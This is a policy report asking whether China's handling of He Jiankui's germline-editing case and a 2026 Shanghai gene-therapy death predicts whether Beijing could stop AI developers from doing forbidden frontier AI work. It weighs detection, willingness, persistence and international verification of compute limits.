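# Does China's policing of rogue biomedical researchers predict control over its AI developers?

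## What would the biomedical record have to predict?

In November 2018, a little-known Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced at a summit in Hong Kong that he had altered the DNA of human embryos and that twin girls had been born as a result. About a year later, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2026, senior researchers in Shanghai lost their posts after a child died in a gene-editing trial. Both cases are relevant to whether the Chinese state could and would stop a Chinese company that did artificial intelligence (AI) work the state had forbidden.

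Gene editing means changing DNA at a chosen place, often with a tool called CRISPR. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so children and their descendants inherit the change. Somatic editing changes the DNA of a patient's body cells, and the change is not inherited. The ISCT (2025), an international society for cell and gene therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium on germline editing because the changes are inherited. He Jiankui edited embryos, which is germline editing. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is itself an offence. Doctors may do somatic editing on a sick child if they have permission, so offences in somatic work usually involve skipping or abusing that permission.

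Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Developers train such a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data. The total number of calculations is the model's training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

In this report, "unsanctioned work" means research or development that the responsible Chinese authorities have forbidden, or that requires their approval and lacks it. A "rogue researcher" is a scientist who does unsanctioned work by evading or deceiving the institutions meant to oversee it.

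### Who oversees what

In China, an ethics committee, usually inside the hospital or university, must first approve research on people. Companies that want to sell a treatment apply to the national drug regulator. Doctors can also start their own clinical studies, called investigator-initiated trials, with their hospital's approval and without going through the drug regulator. The health ministry oversees the hospitals. In early 2019, it drafted rules requiring scientists to seek official approval before risky procedures such as germline editing, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Police and courts get involved when someone may have committed a crime.

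The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and public AI services. Companies register their algorithms or AI services with the authorities, and for public chatbots this filing (*beian*) works in practice as prior approval. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also writes rules. Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, named both bodies when describing new measures on human-like chatbots, which ten ministries had issued jointly. He was speaking by video to a Capitol Hill panel that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in spring 2026. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

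An ethics committee is supposed to act before researchers do anything to a patient, but the chatbot filing requirement applies when a company opens a service to the public, after it has trained the model.

### The precedent argument

People who want to slow AI development often hear the objection "what about China?" David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the Sanders panel that he hears it more than any other reply. An example of China stopping dangerous science would be a good answer, and gene editing looks like such an example.

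The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, used germline editing as a precedent in its March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories wrote that society "has hit pause on other technologies" with potentially catastrophic effects. A footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics, with no mention of China or of who paused these technologies and how. The gain-of-function example is also doubtful, because Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, has since complained about a Wisconsin laboratory that was trying to make a bird flu strain airborne.

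Malo Bourgon came closer to a real argument. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the pursuit of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (May 2026), he said that tens of thousands of people could do germline engineering alone, that scientists had agreed not to, and that the taboo mostly holds. Occasionally somebody breaks it, and then colleagues ostracise that person and funders withdraw their money.

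Bourgon uses germline editing as a precedent for restraining small AI developers whom inspectors wouldn't find. He thinks the controls in an agreement sketched by MIRI could catch the big training runs, because three companies design the chips, one company in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of them, and one company in the Netherlands builds the machines that make them. Under that agreement, the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and register any linked cluster of chips equivalent to about 16 or more H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres). In the germline editing precedent, the restraint comes from fellow scientists and funders, which is a different mechanism from a prison sentence imposed by a Chinese court.

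The claim about China comes from Tegmark, who said in a late-2025 debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, that Beijing watches DeepSeek and its other AI companies much more closely than Washington watches American ones. He added that Beijing has "both the ability and the willingness to stop" work that might cost it control. In July 2026, on Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he again said that Beijing "will never tolerate" a company building something that would overthrow it.

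He sounded more confident than his evidence justified. To show that China's leaders have a motive to control AI, he repeated a story from Elon Musk, who said he told senior officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country in place of the Communist Party. Musk said the officials looked unhappy. To show that the state acts, he cited recent curbs on AI companions and a law that makes companies label AI-generated content. Those rules govern what a service may do to its users, so a developer could obey all of them while training a model of any size. In a clip that Democracy Now! played on the same broadcast, President Trump said the opposite, that China has "virtually no controls". Neither man named a Chinese developer whom the state had stopped partway through a project.

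Combining Bourgon's precedent, which does not involve the Chinese state, with Tegmark's argument about the Chinese state, which lacks a precedent, gives a better argument than either man's own. It goes roughly as follows. When He Jiankui did his work, Chinese law on gene editing was ill defined. A court still convicted him of "illegal medical practice" under a broad statute, as a writer in Asharq Al-Awsat recounts. The state had little political stake in embryos but has a very large one in anything that could threaten its rule, so it should punish a reckless AI developer more harshly than it punished him. The developer should also be easier to find, since an embryologist needs a laboratory bench and some willing parents, while a frontier training run needs months of work in a data centre that draws as much power as a small city. If China could police He, whose case was harder and mattered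 less to it, it can police AI developers.

This is a serious argument and parts of it may well be right. But it has a few weak joints.

The biomedical record would have to predict, among other things, whether China can act in time. He Jiankui announced the gene-edited twins after they were born, so his prison sentence is direct evidence that China punishes violations but only indirect evidence that it prevents them. Punishment would be enough for many AI rules. If a developer leaks personal data, the state can penalize it afterwards and deter others. But advocates of a halt worry about a system that nobody can recall once it exists, so the state would have to intervene before the training run finishes.

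The biomedical record would also have to predict whether Chinese officials would recognize a dangerous AI model. In the Cognitive Revolution debate, Tegmark's opponent, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, doubted that any leading American lab would release a model that looked likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it for morning sickness if they had known it caused severe birth defects. That is a fair answer, but it applies equally to Beijing and so counts against his own argument. Officials can act only against dangers they have noticed, and no company will tell them that its new model threatens the state.

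The same episode also supports the opposite reading. An essayist in The New York Review of Books (2019) wrote that scientists have often imagined China as a "threatening, lawless fringe" that shelters bad actors. The first gene-edited babies were indeed born there. The case suggests lax control up to the births and strict control after the announcement.

### Five conditions of enforcement

"China can stop it" bundles together several separate abilities. For a state to enforce a prohibition, five conditions have to hold.

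Control requires a rule that forbids the act in terms an official or a judge can apply. In He Jiankui's case, that rule was a general statute on medical practice. A rule for AI is harder to write. Ball's main objection to a ban on superintelligence is that a statute would have to define it, and that any workable definition would also cover systems people want, such as one that settles most open problems in mathematics. Tegmark would leave the term out, name the harms society won't accept, and require the company to show that its system won't cause them. MIRI proposes a training compute limit of 10^24 FLOP, which an inspector can check far more easily than whether a system is "dangerous". But Bourgon concedes that developers already train above that limit, so a government that adopted it would be forbidding things its own companies do now.

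The biomedical record would also have to predict whether the authorities can detect violations in time to matter. He Jiankui made detection much easier by announcing his result to an international audience, which a developer with something to hide would not do.

The state also needs control over something the offender can't do without. A clinician needs access to patients and a hospital, while an AI firm needs chips, electricity, staff and official favour. That control weakens if the people or the computers are abroad.

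A government with the power to punish a company may not be willing to, especially if it is a favoured firm, one whose success the central or a local government treats as a policy goal and supports with money, contracts or protection. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, told the Sanders panel that Chinese practice is to avoid heavy punishment where it may not work, "except for clear danger to public interest". If he is right, an AI developer can expect leniency until officials decide that the danger is clear. That is easy to decide about a secretly edited pregnancy but hard to decide about a training run that has not yet harmed anyone.

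Finally, the record would have to predict that enforcement will last. China often relies on short, intense, centrally ordered campaigns against a class of violations instead of steady routine policing. A campaign can clear up a scandal and then fade. Trivium China's *Technology should be ethical* connects Beijing's interest in science ethics with its wish to avoid another He Jiankui scandal, which suggests that the interest may last. Controlling AI would require more persistence. On Clearer Thinking, Bourgon wanted a halt to last something like 10 or 20 years, and he pointed out that developers can match a given level of capability with far less compute two years later, so enforcement would have to continue even as violations became easier each year.

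These conditions have different causes, so doing well on one is weak evidence of doing well on the others. Detection depends on physical traces and on people who report what they know, while willingness to punish depends on politics, including whether the state favors the offender. A state that punishes harshly can still miss most violations.

Strong evidence for one condition adds little if the others remain uncertain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. If He Jiankui's sentence settled the question of willingness, that chance would rise only to 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. And if detection has only a 20 per cent chance, the chance that all five hold can't exceed 20 per cent, however harshly the courts punish offenders.

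### Four kinds of AI case

"An AI developer who crosses a forbidden line" could describe quite different people.

| Case | What happens | Condition most in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A small developer who never registered with anyone does forbidden work | Detection |
| B | A leading firm goes beyond what the authorities allowed it to do | Willingness |
| C | A local government backs a project against central policy | Willingness, and detection by the centre |
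| D | The central government itself approves a project that outsiders think breaks a commitment | None of the five applies |

He Jiankui worked around the institutions meant to oversee him, so his episode looks most like case A. The Shanghai dismissals involved senior researchers at an established institution. They look more like case B, and so may be the more informative precedent for big AI companies. Neither episode obviously resembles case C, in which the officials closest to the project, who would normally report a breach, have a stake in its success.

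Case D falls outside policing because the state itself authorises the breach. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to a ceiling on training compute and Beijing then authorised a run above it. The run would not be unsanctioned work under the earlier definition, because the responsible authority approved it, so that authority would have no offender to catch. China could fully meet all five conditions and the run would still go ahead. A state that controls its companies well would also be good at keeping the run quiet.

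Other governments would need a way to verify compliance. MIRI's draft agreement borrows from arms control for this. It includes declared and monitored facilities, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects another of cheating. If the biomedical record shows that Beijing can control its scientists, then Beijing could probably make its companies honour a commitment that it wanted to keep. But prison sentences for rogue researchers can't show whether it would want to keep one.

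### How to judge a prediction by analogy

An analogy predicts well when the new case shares the features that produced the old outcome. Embryo editing and frontier AI both involve clever people and frightening possibilities, but that is relevant only if cleverness or fright put He Jiankui in prison. The writer in Asharq Al-Awsat credits outrage among scientists and the public. If that is right, the precedent applies to AI violations that cause a scandal but not to a quiet training run with no victim. Defiance of the authorities may have been enough by itself, in which case the precedent covers both cases A and B. Or it may have mattered that no powerful body stood to lose much from his conviction, and then the precedent may not cover a favoured firm.

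Bourgon applied this test to his own side's favourite comparison, between AI and nuclear weapons. He said that the destruction of two cities had shown everyone the stakes of nuclear weapons, and that the weapons offered little economic benefit. AI differs on both counts. Embryo editing is more like nuclear weapons on the second, since few people stood to get rich from it. But governments can restrain a technology that has commercial value. Bourgon agreed that they had slowed nuclear power to a crawl despite its benefits, though he thinks that was a mistake.

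He Jiankui's case alone can't show which of these explanations is right, because all the proposed causes were present at once. Separating them requires cases that differ in one feature at a time, such as a senior offender backed by a prestigious hospital, or an AI company that broke a rule while officials were counting on it to succeed.

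## How was He Jiankui caught, punished and later treated?

He Jiankui was a biophysicist with no medical licence, and the charge that sent him to prison depended on his not having one. He had studied at Rice and Stanford universities in the United States, then opened a laboratory at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, where he became an associate professor. Chinese officials more or less described him as acting alone and in secret, but the claim that he acted alone is at best half right.

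### A scientist the state had promoted

Until November 2018 his career looked like an official success story. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021), an ethics paper on the conditions behind the experiment, describes his rise. The central government picked him for its Thousand Talents Plan, a leading state programme for scientists. In 2017 the state broadcaster CCTV profiled him in a series on Chinese technology as the inventor of a gene-sequencing machine that beat Western ones. Central and local governments supported him generously, and with public and private investment he came to own six companies and became a large shareholder in seven. Chen and colleagues put his wealth at several billion yuan (hundreds of millions of dollars), though presumably most of that was the paper value of his shares.

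He also hoped to make money from edited children. MIT Technology Review (2019), summarising an investigation by the journal Science, reported that from August 2018 he met several times with John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, and discussed opening a clinic together in China. He also talked with advisers about a company that would engineer children to resist HIV, heart attacks and other health problems, perhaps for rich foreigners travelling to China or Thailand. By then one woman was already pregnant with the edited twins.

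He Jiankui did not run the experiment alone. Michael Deem, his former adviser at Rice, said he took part, according to the Associated Press (AP) report carried in TRT World's *First gene-edited babies claimed in China*. Deem also held what he called "a small stake" in two of the companies. An unpublished manuscript describing the experiment lists ten authors.

The government of Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen, gave a simpler account. Its investigators found that He had "raised funds and organized researchers on his own", as the state news agency Xinhua put it in *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). The investigators had a reason to favor that conclusion, because their own province and city had hosted his laboratory and companies, and any accomplice in an official post might well have been a colleague.

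Several observers found the official version too simple. The Hong Kong bioethicist 區結成 (2020), in *2020 再看基因編輯嬰兒*, wrote that reducing the affair to lawbreaking by individuals and institutions would not solve the underlying problem of research ethics. Chen Bingzhong, a former director of the China Institute of Health Education, said in Radio Free Asia's *China Jails Scientist Who Gene-Edited Babies, Two Medical Researchers* that he thought He must have had powerful backing and that his employer had long known what he was doing. Chen gave no evidence for either claim. In early 2019 journalists reported on documents suggesting that state money may have paid for part of the experiment, but such funding would not show that officials knew what He planned to do. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, a later paper on the ethics of CRISPR policy, lists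 his company finances and political support among the details that remain unclear.

Public evidence indicates that the state helped pay for He Jiankui's rise, but nobody has shown that any official knew he planned to implant edited embryos. The authorities jailed a man they had honoured, which is somewhat better evidence that they are willing to punish than jailing an obscure crank would have been.

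### How he got past the checks

He started the project in June 2016 and, between March 2017 and November 2018, recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. Chen and colleagues report that neither twin had the deletion he was aiming for and that the procedure also changed their DNA in other places.

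The rules required him to get an ethics committee's approval and barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, which includes in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

He got around the first rule by forging the ethics approval. His manuscript claimed that the ethics committee of Shenzhen Harmonicare Women's and Children's Hospital had approved the study in March 2017 and that he kept the committee's director constantly informed. The hospital denies having reviewed the study and calls the signatures forgeries, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. Provincial investigators and later the court concluded that the approval certificate was fake. Medical ethics authorities in Shenzhen said they had never received an application, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Gene-Editing Scientist He Jiankui Jailed for 3 Years*.

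He Jiankui sent other people to take the blood tests in place of the volunteers, so the clinic's results came back negative for HIV.

He still needed doctors to place the embryos in the women. Xinhua's account of the verdict, quoted by Sixth Tone, calls these doctors "unwitting" and attributes the embryo transfers to his deception. He had inside help from Zhang Renli of Guangdong General Hospital's reproductive medicine centre, who injected the embryos, and from an embryologist, Qin Jinzhou. The couples may not have fully understood the project either, since their consent form described it as AIDS vaccine research. He declined to tell AP where he had done the work.

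His university disowned the project as soon as it became public. It said that he had worked off campus, that neither the university nor his department knew about the project, and that he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018. But by then the project was 20 months old and he had been recruiting couples for almost a year, so he was still working for the university as usual during most of the preparation.

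The checks were all weak because each institution relied on a document or blood sample from the people it was supposed to be checking. Anyone holding the ethics certificate could have verified it by calling Harmonicare, but the published findings don't mention anyone who did. The blood test didn't verify the donor's identity.

According to Chen and colleagues, He Jiankui had told many scientific peers what he intended, including members of the international research community. They consider why this did not stop him one of the most perplexing questions about the case. In *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, three Chinese bioethicists blamed secrecy at an earlier stage. He Jiankui said he had done countless animal experiments, but he never published them, and the bioethicists argued that publication would have alerted colleagues to watch him.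 That may be too hopeful, because several colleagues knew much more than an animal paper would have told them and he still carried on.

### Reporters got there first

On 8 November 2018 the team registered the study with the public Chinese Clinical Trial Registry, naming Qin as the applicant. On 25 November Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review published a story based on the registry documents. He Jiankui had planned to reveal the births at the summit in Hong Kong a few days later, but after the story appeared he posted five videos on YouTube the same day. AP, which had already interviewed him, published its own account the next day. On 28 November he spoke at the summit, defended the work and disclosed a second pregnancy.

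No public evidence shows that a regulator found any of this before the reporters did. The bioethicists in Issues in Science and Technology wrote that government regulators were as shocked as everyone else. Xu Nanping, the vice-minister of science and technology, referred on television to the case "as media have reported", according to *Researcher who edited human gene suspended* (2018), an article on the National Health Commission's website. If Chen Bingzhong was right that the university knew, then somebody did detect the experiment but kept quiet, which did nothing to stop it.

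The team registered the trial itself, and the entry was public for 17 days before a journalist acted on it. Even an official who had read it on the first day would have been too late to protect the twins. Accounts put their birth in October or November 2018, so the pregnancy was over or nearly so when the team registered the trial.

The second pregnancy was at an early stage when the authorities learned of it. Investigators promised the woman medical observation, and the court confirmed in its verdict 13 months later that a third edited child had been born. The authorities could have ethically prevented these births only before implantation, but for the 29 months from June 2016 to November 2018 nobody in authority appears to have known that there was anything to prevent. Of the five conditions of enforcement, only detection plainly failed.

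### From suspension to sentence

The state moved fast after the announcement. Shenzhen's government joined a provincial investigation on 27 November. On 29 November, four days after the first news story, the science ministry ordered the people involved to stop all scientific activity, and Xu called the case "shocking and unacceptable". The health ministry sent a working group. China Daily reported that Premier Li Keqiang called for severe punishment of academic misconduct in December. MIT Technology Review reported that by January He Jiankui was believed to be under house arrest in Shenzhen.

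The first official reaction had been praise from People's Daily Online, one of the most influential state outlets, which celebrated the births as a historic breakthrough in using gene editing to prevent disease. It deleted the article as details came out and the condemnation spread. More than a hundred Chinese scientists had signed a statement against the experiment on 26 November, and hundreds more followed. The change from praise at the start of the week to a suspension order by Thursday gives some support to the view that outrage drove the punishment. However, one web editor's enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the ministries thought, and the editor may not have known the rules.

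On 21 January 2019 the province published its preliminary findings, and the university dismissed He Jiankui the same day. The investigators said the state had explicitly banned what he did, and promised to hand anyone suspected of a crime to the police. But *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University*, a Nature article reprinted in Scientific American, noted that Xinhua's account didn't identify the laws or regulations he had broken.

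The vagueness arose because the state had prohibited such work without making it a crime. Ethical guidelines issued in 2003 forbade anyone to implant a genetically modified embryo, or to keep one for research beyond 14 days. According to Chen and colleagues, those guidelines were not legally binding, and China had no explicit and binding rules on altering the human genome. The bioethicists in Issues in Science and Technology add that the older research regulations specified no penalties.

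Prosecutors got round this by charging He, Zhang and Qin with illegal medical practice, the offence of treating patients without a doctor's qualification. The court accepted that editing and implanting embryos counted as medicine, and none of the three was qualified to practise, so the charge applied. It isn't obvious that it would also have applied to a licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing. Chen Xingliang, a law professor at Peking University, told Xinhua in *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) that even qualified doctors must not break laws and regulations, but he named no crime that such a doctor would commit. China added a specific offence for such work to its criminal law only in 2021.

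The Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen announced its judgment on 30 December 2019. It had closed the trial to the public, citing privacy, and all three defendants had pleaded guilty.

| Defendant | Workplace | Prison term | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He Jiankui | Southern University of Science and Technology, until January 2019 | Three years | 3 million yuan (about $430,000) |
| Zhang Renli | Guangdong General Hospital | Two years | 1 million yuan |
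| Qin Jinzhou | Southern University of Science and Technology (Scientific American) or Third Affiliated Hospital of Shenzhen University (Sixth Tone) | 18 months, suspended for two years | 500,000 yuan |

According to Xinhua's account, as translated by the trade publication GEN, health officials also blacklisted the three and barred them for life from assisted reproduction services. Science officials barred them for life from state research funding and from seeking approval to work with China's human genetic resources, which are biological samples and data from people.

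The bans and the prison term must have mattered far more to He Jiankui than the fine. If his wealth really was several billion yuan, the 3 million yuan fine was about a thousandth of it. Before the trial, law academics had told Nature that practising medicine without adequate qualifications could bring up to ten years in prison. Chen Bingzhong thought the three-year sentence was a bit too lenient and suggested 13 years.

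Censors had widely suppressed discussion of the case on Chinese social media, and some researchers suspected that the government would avoid a trial because it would attract more attention, as Tang Li of Fudan University explained in another Nature article, reprinted as Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*. The government prosecuted him anyway, which is good evidence that it was willing to punish him.

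The Chinese state was less willing to pursue others involved. Of the ten people named as authors on the manuscript, only the three defendants had faced penalties by early January 2020. The provincial investigators had promised to punish "relevant personnel and organizations", but reports of the verdict mention no sanction against the university, any hospital or any official who had supported He Jiankui. Xinhua's English report of the verdict did not name the institutions where Zhang and Qin worked.

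### After prison

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022, a little over two years after the verdict, so the authorities had presumably counted earlier time in custody. In November he posted photographs from "the first day for Jiankui He Lab", according to Fortune (2023). The laboratory was in Beijing, and he said he would develop affordable gene therapies for rare diseases, beginning with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. The laboratory may have been modest at first. Michigan Public's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023) describes a reporter finding him that June in a mostly empty co-working office on the edge of the city.

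Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, predicted after the trial that He was unlikely to work again as a researcher at a Chinese institution or university, but Wuchang University of Technology later employed him. He Jiankui also told an online round table that a Silicon Valley investor had offered him $1 million to help start a company working on Alzheimer's disease, Ling reports in *He Jiankui, China biologist behind gene-edited babies, reveals million-dollar US work offer*.

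He couldn't easily take up such an offer now, because the Chinese government has confiscated his passport. That detail comes from the fullest recent account of his life, Andrew Higgins's January 2026 interview in the New York Times, which the Bangkok Post reprinted. Higgins (2026), *The outcast gene-editor*, and the long version of the same story in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, *Kineski "doktor Frankenštajn" vjeruje da su ljudi sada spremni da prihvate njegov rad*, describe a comfortable confinement. He lives in a state-supported research centre north of Beijing, where a financial sponsor provides him with a spacious flat and a bodyguard. He won't discuss his current affiliations or patrons. He says he does gene-editing research on Alzheimer's and Duchenne muscular dystrophy in a Beijing laboratory, using only mice, and that a state medical academy in Shenzhen has recently offered him a job.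 The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group, reposted a different account in which he has no laboratory or academic affiliation, so even the basic facts of his working life are uncertain.

The passport is the strongest evidence that the state still controls him. His research is also consistent with that control, because work on mice requires neither a fertility clinic nor approval to use human genetic material, both of which his lifetime bans deny him.

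Benjamin Hurlbut, an associate professor at Arizona State University who has known He Jiankui for years, told Higgins that He was strangely free for someone in a country so practised in censorship. With China advancing in biotechnology and its relations with the West worsening, Hurlbut said, officials seem to see him as a possible asset. This would be a partial rehabilitation. His home in a state-backed centre supports that reading, as does the Shenzhen offer, if it is real. But the only public source for the offer is He Jiankui, who has good reason to want to appear sought after. The Bangkok Post's summary line that China is "betting on" him overstates the story itself, which describes him as neither fully rehabilitated nor silenced.

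Officials may simply have kept control of the few things he would need to make another gene-edited baby, without caring much what he says to journalists. This narrow control has lasted more than seven years, which counts in favour of the persistence condition, though watching the world's most notorious gene editor doesn't demand much of a state. If he took up the Shenzhen post, that would be a better sign of rehabilitation than anything he says in an interview.

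*Baby Maker*, a WIRED profile from the spring of 2026, reported that He Jiankui hopes to modify embryos again (Mullin, 2026). Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who wrote a book on the scandal, said in the Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that hundreds if not thousands of scientists could have done the original experiment, given the money and the stupidity. He Jiankui would find it harder to secure willing couples, a fertility clinic and either official approval or another way round it.

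## What happened when the researcher was senior and the hospital prestigious?

Qiu Zilong was an established scientist working with a nationally prominent hospital when a girl died of a gene-editing treatment his team had designed. He was deputy director of the Songjiang Research Institute, a brain research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine. 虎嗅网's *首例脑部基因编辑试验与一名6岁女孩之死* (2026) reports that his team's work on genetically modified monkeys made the 2016 list of China's ten leading scientific advances. The hospital, Xinhua, belongs to the same medical school and was the first in China to perform open-heart surgery on infants. The girl died there in March 2025, and the public did not learn of her death for almost 16 months.

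Qiu's case is the closest parallel in the biomedical record to a well-connected AI developer getting into trouble. He Jiankui forged his ethics approval, but Qiu's trial had a real one, so it wasn't strictly unsanctioned. The researchers and the hospital did wrong in how they handled the approval and in what they kept quiet afterwards.

Two investigations supply most of the facts. On 23 July 2026, Borrell told the parents' story in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*, written for Science magazine and Retraction Watch, a publication that tracks problems in scientific papers. Shanghai's municipal investigators released their findings on 13 November, and the full Chinese text is in 第一财经's *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026). The investigators gave only surnames, but press reports identify the main figures as Qiu, his colleague Yang Kan and Yu Yongguo, the doctor who led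 the clinical study.

### A treatment for one patient

The girl, whom the reporters called Mei, was six and had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, caused by a single wrong letter in the gene CHD3. Doctors know of about 237 patients worldwide. The syndrome delays speech, learning and movement, but it usually doesn't get worse or threaten life. Yet the hospital told her in its consent form for children that "over time, it can get more serious".

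Her parents had tried several leading hospitals before they contacted Qiu in July 2023 and asked for a custom therapy. Qiu's team planned to use base editing, a form of gene editing that changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. A virus stripped of its own genes, injected into her spinal fluid, would carry the editor into her brain cells. She would be the first person to receive gene editing aimed at the brain.

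The family paid for much of the work. The investigators counted 5.337 million yuan in payments (about $800,000, as converted in Global Times' *Shanghai probes gene-editing study after child's death*). Of this, 3.458 million yuan went to a company in Guangzhou that made the virus, 1.379 million to a company in Sichuan that tested safety in large animals, and 500,000 to an education foundation as a donation. The parents told reporters they had paid $860,000.

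They also gave members of the research team money and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan. Yang received 900,000 yuan and expensive liquor, Qiu received liquor and electronics worth about 100,000 yuan, and two junior members, surnamed Zhang and Yuan, received 30,000 yuan each. None of the four declared the money or gifts when they published their research. The investigators said the recipients had since returned them or handed them over.

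### Approval without the evidence

Xinhua ran the study as an investigator-initiated trial, so the hospital could approve it without the national drug regulator. *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, a CNN report by McCarthy, cites Chinese researchers who counted more than a thousand such trials of cell and gene therapies since 2015. These trials had enrolled over 30,000 people, twice as many as the trials under the national regulator.

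Xinhua's ethics committee noticed that the evidence was thin and asked the research team for more material on toxicity and safety. The team did not provide it, but the committee approved the study anyway on 2 January 2025, so nobody had to forge anything to get approval.

The results of the monkey safety tests came in February, after the approval. According to 虎嗅网's article on the girl's death, every dose had damaged the animals' livers, and data from the first month after infusion were missing. Qiu's team did not promptly tell Yu about the test report, whose warnings went unheeded. The investigators treated this as a failure of communication between the institute and the hospital, but Yang belonged to both groups, as a leading member of Qiu's team and an associate researcher at Xinhua. The investigators did not say when he learned of the monkey results.

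The consent form the family signed on 20 February listed serious complications but did not highlight the risk of death. Science reviewed recordings in which Qiu assured the family there would be "no safety catastrophes", according to McCarthy. CNN could not independently verify the reporters' account, but the official findings later confirmed most of it, including the weak approval and flawed consent form.

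Doctors injected the girl, the study's only patient, with the treatment on 24 March. Three days later she had a fever, then signs of severe kidney damage, and on 31 March she died. At an emergency meeting on 2 April, the ethics committee attributed her death to thrombotic microangiopathy, a complication of the gene therapy in which clots form in the smallest blood vessels. It ordered the study to end.

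### What officials did before the public knew

In September 2025 a Shanghai district health department fined Xinhua about 24,000 yuan ($3,600). It found that the hospital had not supervised the trial properly or registered it as commercially funded research, according to 张 (2026), in *《科学》报道6岁女童接受基因编辑试验后死亡 涉事医学院回应*. The fine was less than 0.5% of what the family had paid for the research. The hospital required Yu to have verbal counselling, and nobody offered the parents compensation, according to the Science investigation, as relayed in The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene-editing trial draws fire* (2026). Qiu received no public sanction.

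District officials in Shanghai therefore knew enough to punish the hospital ten months before any journalist published the story, but their response was trivial and secret. In He Jiankui's case, by contrast, no regulator appears to have known anything.

The district may not have known about every offence. There is no sign that it had found the gifts, and the misleading journal paper, which investigators eventually counted among the main offences, came later. But the approval without safety evidence was in the hospital's own files, and the department had good reason to check them because it was already penalising the hospital for poor supervision of this trial.

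The secrecy continued for months after the fine. Qiu's team had submitted a paper on its animal research to Nature in December 2024 and was still revising it when the girl died. Nature published it on 18 February 2026, with no mention of a human trial, a death or the family's money. The Straits Times reported that the paper also left out liver and kidney problems in monkeys. Retraction Watch later pointed out that an earlier, publicly posted draft had thanked families for their support. Nature's deputy editor said the team had never told the journal about a planned or ongoing human trial. Xinhua, whose committee had linked the treatment to a death, announced the paper on its website and later removed the announcement.

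The bereaved parents learned of the paper that month and asked the university to investigate and have it retracted. The university refused, and the medical school took no visible action despite the parents' direct complaint.

### After foreign reporters published

The Science story appeared on 23 July 2026. Three days later the medical school announced a task force and promised serious consequences. On 30 July the Chinese news magazine Caixin reported that a separate, higher-level inquiry was under way. The Shanghai Party committee and city government eventually ran an investigation in which four panels of experts examined the hospital, the research data, the medical ethics and the integrity of the paper. The committee and government's notice of 13 November opens by giving the Science report as the reason for the inquiry.

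The investigators found no fabricated data in the Nature paper, but they found that the team had described some methods inaccurately and had presented data from one batch in separate parts without explaining it. They penalized eight people and four institutions.

| Person or institution | Role | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qiu Zilong | Deputy director of the Songjiang Research Institute, leader of the preclinical research | Dismissal; five-year ban from government science projects and awards; entry in a database of serious research integrity violations |
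| Yang Kan | Associate researcher at Xinhua, member of Qiu's team, first author of the paper | Dismissal, with the same ban and database entry |
| Yu Yongguo | Head of Xinhua's research department, leader of the clinical study | Loss of the department headship; demotion by two grades; five-year bar on promotion, science projects, awards and recruiting postgraduates; database entry |
| Shi | Head of the ethics committee's office | Loss of that post and of Communist Party posts; demotion by one grade |
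| Sun | Then director of Xinhua's clinical research and innovation centre | Loss of Party posts; demotion by one grade |
| Xu | Then vice-president of Xinhua and chair of its ethics committee | Serious warning from the Party |
| Zhang and Yuan | Members of Qiu's team | Administrative warnings |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine | Parent of the institute and of Xinhua | Formal summons by city officials; order to manage its institutions better |
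| Songjiang Research Institute | Site of the preclinical research | Written self-criticism and corrective work |
| Xinhua Hospital | Site of the trial | Formal summons; written self-criticism and corrective work; administrative penalty from Yangpu district |
| Songjiang District Central Hospital | Not explained | Formal summons; written self-criticism and corrective work; administrative penalty from Songjiang district |

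The two administrative penalties are hard to assess. City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* reports that the investigators did not say what the penalties were or detail the second hospital's role. The investigators also gave no date for Xinhua's penalty, so it could be a new one or the September 2025 fine under another description.

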